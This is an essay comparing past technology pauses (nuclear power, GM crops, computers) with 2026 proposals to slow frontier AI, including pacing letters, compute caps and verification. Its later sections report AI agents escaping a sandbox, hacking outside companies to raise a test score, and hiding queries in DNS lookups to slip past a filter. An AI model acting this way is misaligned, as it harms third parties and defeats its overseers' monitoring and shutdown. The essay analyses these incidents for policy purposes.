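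Recent Asian plants suggest that strict rules don't have to make nuclear power ruinously expensive. Jeff McMahon's *3 Reasons Nuclear Power Plants Are More Expensive in the West* quotes an MIT contributor who puts costs at $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt in Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, and above $8,000 in the West, and who recommends better construction management. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that other countries could learn from China by strengthening their regulations and domestic supply chains. Regulation probably did cause a large part of the American cost increase, but mostly because it kept changing. Utilities can plan for strict rules, but they lose years when they have to rebuild finished work to meet new ones.

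Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973, so utilities would have cancelled some reactors under any rules. Where they burned fossil fuels instead, people died from the pollution. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in The Lancet in 2007 that air pollution from European power stations causes about 24.5 deaths for each terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) generated from coal, 2.8 from gas and 0.05 from nuclear power. A large reactor produces about seven terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, 30 of the cancelled American reactors would have prevented about 5,100 deaths a year if they had replaced coal plants, but fewer than 600 if they had replaced gas plants.

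Slowing nuclear power probably killed more people than it saved where the alternative was coal. Nobody knows how many accidents the extra rules prevented, but on the same estimates, reactors would have had to be about fifty times as deadly to match gas and nearly five hundred times as deadly to match coal. Those averages may understate the danger of a rare disaster, but the margin is very wide.

### Genetically modified crops

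A genetically modified crop carries genes that scientists have inserted or altered in a laboratory, for example so that it survives weedkiller or poisons insects that eat it. American farmers began planting such crops on a large scale in 1996, and these crops now make up more than 90 percent of the country's corn, soybeans and cotton.

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Several member states had refused to consider applications until the rules were stricter, and no law set an end date. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. Approvals had resumed by then, but mostly for imports. In 2015 the EU let its members ban cultivation, and more than half did so for all or part of their territory. European farmers have grown almost no modified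 crops except one type of insect-resistant corn, mainly in Spain.

European shoppers and farmers gave up less than the restrictions on genetically modified crops suggest. European livestock eat large amounts of imported modified soybeans, so the restrictions moved much of the growing to the Americas. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that the technology had made American corn, soybean or cotton yields rise faster. They also found no evidence that the food was less safe than ordinary food, so the restrictions seem to have done little to protect Europeans' health.

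Poorer countries may have lost more. Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children. The rice's inventors described it in *Science* in 2000. The Philippines approved it for planting in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in 2024.

The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that the delay in approving Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over the previous decade. They also calculated that the delay made sense only if the Indian government believed approval would cost at least $199 million a year. That figure measures how strong the objections would have had to be, although people sometimes quote it as money India lost.

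Both results depend on the rice having been ready in the early 2000s. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much better one appeared only in 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover have argued that the wait was due more to breeders than to protesters, because breeders had not yet produced a variety that yielded as well as ordinary rice. In 2014 the institute developing Golden Rice admitted that yields in its field trials had been too low. Regulation probably slowed the breeding as well, since each trial needed a permit, and vandals destroyed one trial in 2013. If the rules and protests caused five of the years of delay, the economists' average of 140,000 life-years per year implies a loss of 700,000 in India, or 140,000 if they caused only one. Either would be a very large loss to accept in order to avoid a danger that nobody has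 found.

### What would have to build up during a pause

Opponents of pauses often warn of an overhang, meaning unused potential that builds up while work is stopped and allows a sudden jump when it resumes. If that happens, society gets extra years during the pause but then has to adapt to several years of progress at once.

For this to happen, the technology must depend on some input that keeps improving during the pause, such as an engine or an electronic part. The halted technology must be able to use the improved input without much redesign. Enough skilled people and money must also return when the pause ends, or the improvements will go unused.

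In late 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, then a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for graphs in which steady technological improvement stopped, then resumed much faster and returned to the old trend. He went through several hundred graphs from 21 historical studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries. When he found a similar pattern, he checked whether an outside event had caused the pause and whether better inputs had caused the recovery.

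He found one partial example, the land speed record. It had risen steadily until 1939, when war diverted engineers and factories. It then barely moved until 1963, when it was broken by a car with a jet engine, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime. The record rose very fast over the next two years, but it did not quite return to its old trend and soon stalled again.

The capacity of optical cables paused and then fully recovered, which fits the pattern more closely. But the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cable needed three inventions to work together. Heninger also considered alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933 while factories elsewhere improved. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden fall in the cost of making alcohol.

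Readers suggested warships as an example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and aircraft carriers, and after the limits lapsed the United States built carriers very quickly and had much better planes to fly from them. Heninger concluded that the available figures for the size of navies could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Countries would also have built a great many ships for the Second World War even if there had been no treaty.

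One partial case in several hundred graphs is weaker evidence that overhangs are rare than it sounds, because most of those technologies were never interrupted from outside. A fair estimate would divide the number of jumps by the number of interruptions. Heninger did not count the interruptions, and there may have been only a handful.

His explanations are more persuasive than the count. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. Investors and students move to other fields during a ban and may not return. If the halted industry was the main buyer of an input, that input also improves more slowly.

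The history of American nuclear power supports his point about the loss of skill. After a gap of about thirty years, utilities started building reactors again in Georgia and South Carolina. The South Carolina utility abandoned its project because of the cost. The two reactors in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget. Few American companies still knew how to make the parts or supervise the work, and that loss outweighed the improvements in computers, steel and construction equipment during the gap.

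Supersonic flight has not advanced suddenly either. Boom plans an airliner that would fly at 1.7 times the speed of sound, slower than Concorde flew in 1976. Aircraft engines have improved greatly since then, but mainly by adding wide fans that suit slower planes, so Boom has had to develop its own engine.

### Pauses that become permanent

A permanent restriction cannot cause a jump, but it can do more damage than a temporary one. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) divides past moratoria into those that soon ended, like the one on recombinant DNA, and those that became lasting bans, like the ones on human cloning. He estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

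Barnett describes several ways this could happen. Governments might write a lasting ban into law from the start. They might extend a temporary one, as Germany did after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium became part of a plan to close every reactor. Or, without a ban, they might make the rules so strict that nobody builds, as with American nuclear power.

A pause could last longer than its supporters intend because other groups, such as workers afraid for their jobs, would join them in defending it. If companies had to prove that a product was safe before the pause could end, they might never manage it. Barnett adds that fear of an overhang could keep a pause in place, since the expected jump becomes more alarming the longer the pause lasts.

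He also argues that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state. The price of computing has halved every two or three years, so a ban that made computing about ten times as expensive would lose its effect in roughly a decade. Governments would then have to watch more and more people to enforce the ban.

Heninger replied that societies usually get by without a technology they have stopped. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that no reactor started in the United States from then on would be finished until 2023. That person might expect a nuclear war or an economic collapse to be the reason. Instead, regulators made reactors uneconomic while the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger thinks a stifled industry often does not move abroad, because it depends on the right people, money and laws, which only a few places have, and that a ban can then work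 for a long time without a police state.

The two are partly discussing different lengths of time. Heninger admits that most of his examples have lasted about fifty years and that history is a much weaker guide to what happens over a thousand years.

The record of commercial technologies mostly supports Barnett on persistence. The FAA said in 1973 that planes might one day fly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground, yet the ban lasted more than fifty years. Europe's moratorium on new crops formally ended after less than six years, but most European farmers still could not plant them. Germany is a less clear example than Barnett suggests. Its parliament had already voted in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and the government had postponed the closures only months before Fukushima. The German moratorium therefore brought back an old policy that many voters wanted.

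These restrictions lasted partly because they weakened the people who might have ended them. After 1971 no American company had a supersonic airliner to sell, so none had much reason to spend money fighting the ban. Pressure for repeal grew once Boom had a plane. By contrast, the recombinant DNA moratorium ended in months because the scientists it restricted still had their laboratories and wanted to use them.

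Heninger is right that none of these restrictions required a police state. Air traffic controllers can see a fast plane on radar, and nobody can hide a nuclear power station. But none of the three restrictions was worldwide, so they don't show whether the world could hold back a highly profitable technology. China built reactors and Brazil grew modified soybeans while other countries held back. The restrictions also did harm, but few people noticed the deaths from coal smoke in the way they would have noticed a collapse, which is one reason a harmful restriction can last so long.

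### If computers had stopped and started again

If the United States had halted work on computers from 1955 to 1960, some of their parts would have kept improving, because radio makers, telephone companies and missile builders all wanted better transistors, and recording studios wanted better magnetic tape. Computer makers could then have skipped the last vacuum-tube machines and resumed with transistors, much as the racing drivers of 1963 resumed with jets. IBM made a similar switch without a pause in 1959, when it delivered the 7090, a transistor version of the vacuum-tube 709 that was about six times as fast.

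If computers had been restricted, magnetic-core memory would not have improved, because it had few buyers outside computing, and nobody would have written better programming languages for machines they could not use.

A rough calculation shows how much of the lost time the industry could have recovered. Let *s* be the share of normal progress that came from parts with other uses, and *k* the speed at which those parts improved during the halt, as a fraction of their usual speed. If the halt lasts *D* years and progress then continues at its old rate, the lasting delay is

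*D* × (1 − *s* × *k*)

In William Nordhaus's price series, five years of normal progress in this period let the same money buy about 8.4 times as much calculation. The table shows how much of that improvement would have been available at once in 1960.

| Share of progress from parts with other uses | Their speed during the halt | Improvement at restart | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | None | 5 years |
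| Half | Half the usual speed | 1.7 times | 3 years 9 months |
| Half | Usual speed | 2.9 times | 2 years 6 months |
| Nine-tenths | Usual speed | 6.8 times | 6 months |

The second and third rows are the most plausible, though nobody has measured *s* for the 1950s. They imply a noticeable jump in 1960, after which computers would still have been two or three years behind, or a little more. The delay would have been longer if programmers and engineers had left permanently for other careers.

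A halt that covered only sales to businesses would have led to a much bigger jump when it ended. The armed forces would have kept buying computers, so memory and programming would have improved almost as usual, and five years of demand from businesses would have built up. In 1960 IBM could have offered them something like the 1401, which drew thousands of orders even without a halt. Factory capacity would have limited deliveries at first, and each customer would still have needed time to learn how to use a computer.

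This could have been worse for clerks than no halt, because many offices that had kept hiring would have dismissed people within the same two or three years.

A five-year halt would probably have ended roughly on schedule, unlike the ban on supersonic flight. IBM would have survived on its tabulators, and it had salesmen in every large city and a strong interest in selling computers. Banks overwhelmed by paper checks would have supported IBM. A halt would have been more likely to become permanent in 1946, when Eckert and Mauchly's small company was almost alone in trying to sell computers and could not have survived five years without a customer.

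## What carries over to slowing AI

In the 1950s and 1960s, nobody with much power over the computer industry tried to hold it back. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies say they want AI to advance more slowly, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has stopped some of its own training more than once. Most measures under discussion would slow the development of more powerful models but let people keep using existing ones.

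### What people are proposing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, for at least six months. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, but training continued. The institute later published a letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. That letter had over 50,000 signatories when AI Safety Newsletter covered it.

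A milder letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28, 2026. Its signers worked for the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models. They included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

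Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it and soon went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step.

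In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and limits on speed. One limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. This would slow recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI designs better AI, which I. J. Good described in 1965. A government agency could lengthen the wait, so the rule would work somewhat like Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit.

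The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a more specific plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Companies would log what their chips do and publish how much computing power goes to each purpose, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Companies would then cap research that makes models more capable at 15 percent of their computing power, and shift computing power to serving customers and to safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

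A simple calculation gives a similar answer. In their example, a company starts out using 64 percent of its computing power for this research. If its total computing power doubles every six months, a 15 percent cap would leave the research with about as much computing power as it would have had a year earlier without the cap, because 64/15 is 4.3, slightly more than two doublings. The company would therefore fall at most about a year behind, and the gap would not keep growing. Halving the cap would add only another six months.

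Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, calls limits like this input limits and thinks companies could game them fairly easily (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026). He would combine them with safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and with direct limits on how much progress it may make at a time. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition of research that makes models more capable. They would count any work that has this effect, even if it also makes models safer. This would close one loophole but also restrict some useful safety research. Sweden's law on computer files had a similar problem, because its broad definition of a file eventually covered almost everyone.

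### AI in 2026 and computers in 1955

Some of the obstacles to restricting computers in 1955 are smaller for AI, and others are larger.

| Feature | Computers in 1955 | AI in 2026 | Is AI easier or harder to restrain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | IBM led, but about eighty organizations built computers during the decade | A few companies train the best models, on chips from very few factories | Easier |
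| State demand | The government paid for most of the work and wanted more of it | Investors and customers pay for most of it, but governments want to stay ahead | Mixed |
| Foreign rivals | Britain was close, and the Soviet Union was falling behind | China is months behind in research, with far less computing power | Harder, unless chip controls hold |
| Speed of improvement | The cost of calculation fell by about a third a year | The computing power needed for a given ability falls by at least two-thirds a year | Harder |
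| Visible harm | Little | AI agents have broken into other companies' systems | Easier |
| Worst case | Lost jobs in most uses; an accidental war in air defense | Vast cyberattacks, loss of control, perhaps human extinction | Easier to justify, but one violation could be enough |

The largest advantage is in hardware. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt, and is not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about indefinite pauses.) AI companies have no easy substitute for these chips, whereas computer makers without magnetic cores could have used drums. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature.

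The US government has less direct control over funding for AI than it had over funding for computers in 1950, because companies like Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, have private investors. They can also lobby against restrictions. But the armed forces could keep the AI they already use under a limit on new training, whereas a ban on computers in 1951 would have deprived the Air Force of its air-defense system.

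The harm is also easier to see. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the internet. To get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, they hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By the end of October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents.

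Collingridge's dilemma only partly applies to AI, because there is already evidence of harm while only a few factories make the chips. But the incidents so far are minor compared with the disasters people fear, so governments would still have to act partly on a forecast.

### Would a pause in 2023 have been useful?

Amodei now wants more time, but he thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause "made little sense" because nobody could have said what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers have plenty to examine in current models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

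The history of computing supports his view of what researchers could have learned during a halt. In a six-month halt in 2023, they could have studied only chatbots that were unable to break out of a test environment, much as researchers in a 1955 halt would have had no networks to defend.

People could have done other useful work in 2023 without a more capable model, though, such as protecting data centers from theft, designing chips that report their location, or training inspectors. Three years later, the employees who signed the July letter wrote that the world still lacked the tools to pace AI. Early preparation would have mattered for computers too, because the 1956 antitrust decree weakened the rental system that could have served as a register.

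Companies and governments could have done this work while training continued, and mostly they did not, so a six-month pause would probably have achieved little. Amodei's argument is therefore convincing about that pause, but it does not excuse the lack of preparation.

He also has an interest in the outcome, since a general slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead. Luo (2026) makes this point about Anthropic and OpenAI in the Beijing News article *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, while accepting that the accidents are real. That interest is a good reason to want rules that apply to every company, but it doesn't affect whether researchers have more to study than they had in 2023.

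### What companies have done alone

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes improvements the company made in the meantime, including stronger barriers around untrusted code and wider automatic monitoring. Monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity being watched.

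Anthropic did not join in. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said the Friday before OpenAI's announcement that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its latest report.

OpenAI's new rules required staff to stop an activity if they could not establish within thirty minutes that an alarm was false, as Fortune (2026) also reported. The rules failed a month later, on September 20. An agent assigned to identify an article's author found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It hid questions in address lookups and got an outside chatbot to answer them. Luo reports that the alarm went off within fifteen minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work and confused staff took two and a half hours to stop the run by hand.

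OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models, and later reported that the pause had ended on October 1. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also links the pause to the September 20 escape. At the end of September the company held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

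These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work quickly when it has a definite fault to fix. They also show that a short pause can be useful, because engineers learned about a real weakness and could repair it before continuing. But they did not slow the industry much. OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6 Astra, by September 11, less than a month after it announced the first pause. At a staff meeting around that time, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) suggested that agreement might be difficult.

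In November Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. It also promised to try a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

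The biologists who held back from recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 gave up little, but an AI company that pauses can lose customers. A competitor that carries on can also profit in secret, which a biologist could hardly have done. Voluntary pauses of more than a few weeks therefore seem unlikely unless companies can check on one another. Even then, companies may need the government's permission to coordinate, because agreements among competitors can break antitrust law.

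### Why restraint may become harder

Barnett describes what governments would need if they ever wanted to halt frontier AI. They would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that would let people train dangerous models with less computing power. Each country would let others verify that it was complying.

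He lists fifteen developments that could make this impossible or much harder. He thinks governments could reverse four of them, such as the political influence of AI companies, and would struggle to reverse another six, such as losing track of chips. The other five are almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a dangerous model and the discovery of more efficient training methods, which researchers cannot unlearn.

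Once a frontier model exists, restricting it becomes much harder. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A large open model takes up about one terabyte of storage, so it can be copied onto an ordinary disk, and no one has found a way to prove that every copy has been deleted. In 1955, an inspector could remove a computer from an office without worrying that its owner had kept a copy.

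Better training methods would also undermine a fixed limit. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If the lower rate held, a model that needs 100,000 chips today could be trained on a single chip about ten and a half years from now. At the higher rate, that would be possible in less than three years. Progress might slow, but chips will also improve. The cost of a fixed amount of calculation fell about 435-fold between 1955 and 1970, by which time licensing computers would have become impractical. The computing power needed for a given AI ability would fall by the same factor in about five and a half years at the lower rate, and in a year and a half at the higher one.

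Barnett therefore wants governments to act before they decide whether to impose a halt. They could require new chips to report their location, limit sales of factory equipment, and encourage small users to rent computing power from large data centers instead of buying chips. Like IBM's rentals, the last step would make it easier to know where the machines were. These steps cost much less than a halt and would also help with milder measures.

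Limits on AI would be easier to verify than limits on computers would have been with the Soviet Union in the 1960s. A weapons laboratory could have hidden one large computer in an ordinary building, but frontier training takes a large data center. Inspectors could use satellite pictures and power supplies to help find one. Secret military data centers would be the hardest to check. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties.

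His analysis does not show how soon the chance to restrain AI will disappear. He says nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he recommends acting early. That is sensible for cheap measures like keeping track of chips, but it is a weaker argument for a halt, because a government could use the same uncertainty to justify stopping at any time.

### How long an agreement could last

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that a pause agreement between the United States and China would become harder to keep over time. Gan models a leader and a follower that is six months behind and makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes twelve months to catch up.

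Both countries then stop making their AI systems more capable but keep buying chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later in the pause has more chips to use. A follower that cheated at the start would need twelve months to overtake a leader that kept to the pause. After one year of pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

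Gan next asks how much monitoring would discourage cheating. In the main example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and succeeds. If the other country catches it in time, both race and it gets 1.0. With a chance *q* of detection, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2*q*

This is no better than 2.5 when *q* is at least 0.32. To reach that probability in less time, inspectors must look harder, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, and in the example it will not pay for enough monitoring once the time available falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

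The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the limit of the calculation |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement never starts |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
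| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | The agreement never starts |

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these numbers are not forecasts. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a cheater would go undetected about two times in three, which governments might find unacceptable even if nobody had a reason to cheat. In the main example, the leader would still reach the final level of AI first after the pause ended, so overtaking matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

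The general result depends on fewer assumptions. If chips accumulate during a pause, the time to respond shrinks. An agreement that also stopped the growth of computing power would prevent this, although customers would then have to share a fixed supply. Cheaper monitoring would help too, so research on verification before an agreement is signed could make it last longer.

### Fears that did not come true

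The history of computers is a reason to distrust confident predictions, including the prediction that everything will be fine. People who oppose restraint often point out that earlier fears about technology were wrong, and this history partly supports them, since the mass unemployment that Wiener feared never came. But early experts also missed real dangers, such as break-ins over a network.

Past false alarms should lower people's estimates of how likely a new danger is, but the size of the danger also matters. In the earlier example, a technology had a 10 percent chance of causing harm equal to 100 years of its benefits, and a one-year wait was worthwhile if it had more than a 9 percent chance of revealing the harm. If the chance of harm is only 1 percent, that threshold rises to 99 percent, which is unrealistic. If the chance of harm is 10 percent but the harm equals 1,000 years of benefits,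 the threshold falls to 0.9 percent. People who agree about the history can therefore disagree about a pause because they differ on how likely and how bad the worst case is.

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a group of AI agents with the same flaws as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledges that that incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. If agents become much more capable by September 2027 and still cause only minor incidents, his case for slowing AI will be weaker.

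### The lead over China

Amodei calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian governments to build powerful AI first. Leicht says it would be a "blunder" to pause and later resume in a worse position. The industry might permanently lose some momentum during a pause, as American nuclear reactor builders did, though much better chips could also allow a sudden jump afterwards.

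Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States depends less on its research lead than people think. That lead is only a few months, and China could erase much of it by stealing models. But American companies have about nine times as much computing power. If China has one unit and uses half of it for research, the United States could use the same amount for research and have 8.5 units left for other uses, seventeen times what China would have left. It could also use more computing power for research than China does and still move more slowly than it does now.

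The history of computing partly supports this argument, since everyday use depended more on how many computers a country had than on when it built the first. But a lead in chips can disappear if a rival smuggles chips or learns to make them. Export controls also explain only a small part of the Soviet lag in ordinary computers. Anthropic also wants democracies to protect their lead in computing power. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three chip bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. If the controls fail, pacing by one country becomes much riskier.

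Gan's model gives another reason not to rely on American restraint alone. In the model, a twelve-month pause by the leading country, with continued safety research, lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent if the first country to finish makes everyone safe. If the follower carries on and remains dangerous, the chance falls only from 99 to 94 percent. Both results assume that unrestrained AI is extremely dangerous, so the difference between the two reductions is more informative than the percentages themselves.

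### Critics who want more than pacing

Other critics think the current proposals are too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained, in comments that Mowshowitz quotes, that the July letter was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz would also go further than the letter but defends its caution, because vaguer wording attracted more signatures.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has estimated how little time Amodei's measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median figures:

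| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay slowed progress by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It implies that progress continued at about 94 percent of its normal rate during those six weeks. Stopping the most visible activity achieves little if people and chips move to other work.

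These figures come from one group's model, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. Even if the true delays were three times as long, the longest in the table would be little more than a year. Congress took seven years to get from hearings on automation to a large retraining program. A delay of a few months could help engineers fix a known fault, but it would not give a legislature time to respond to mass unemployment.

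Lifland would prefer to pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. He thinks people need many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, far longer than the United States' lead. Larsen and Dean expect their one-year delay to be "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to agree on something that lasts. A slowdown of many years would face the problem Gan describes, so negotiators would have to limit the supply of chips as well as the research done with them.
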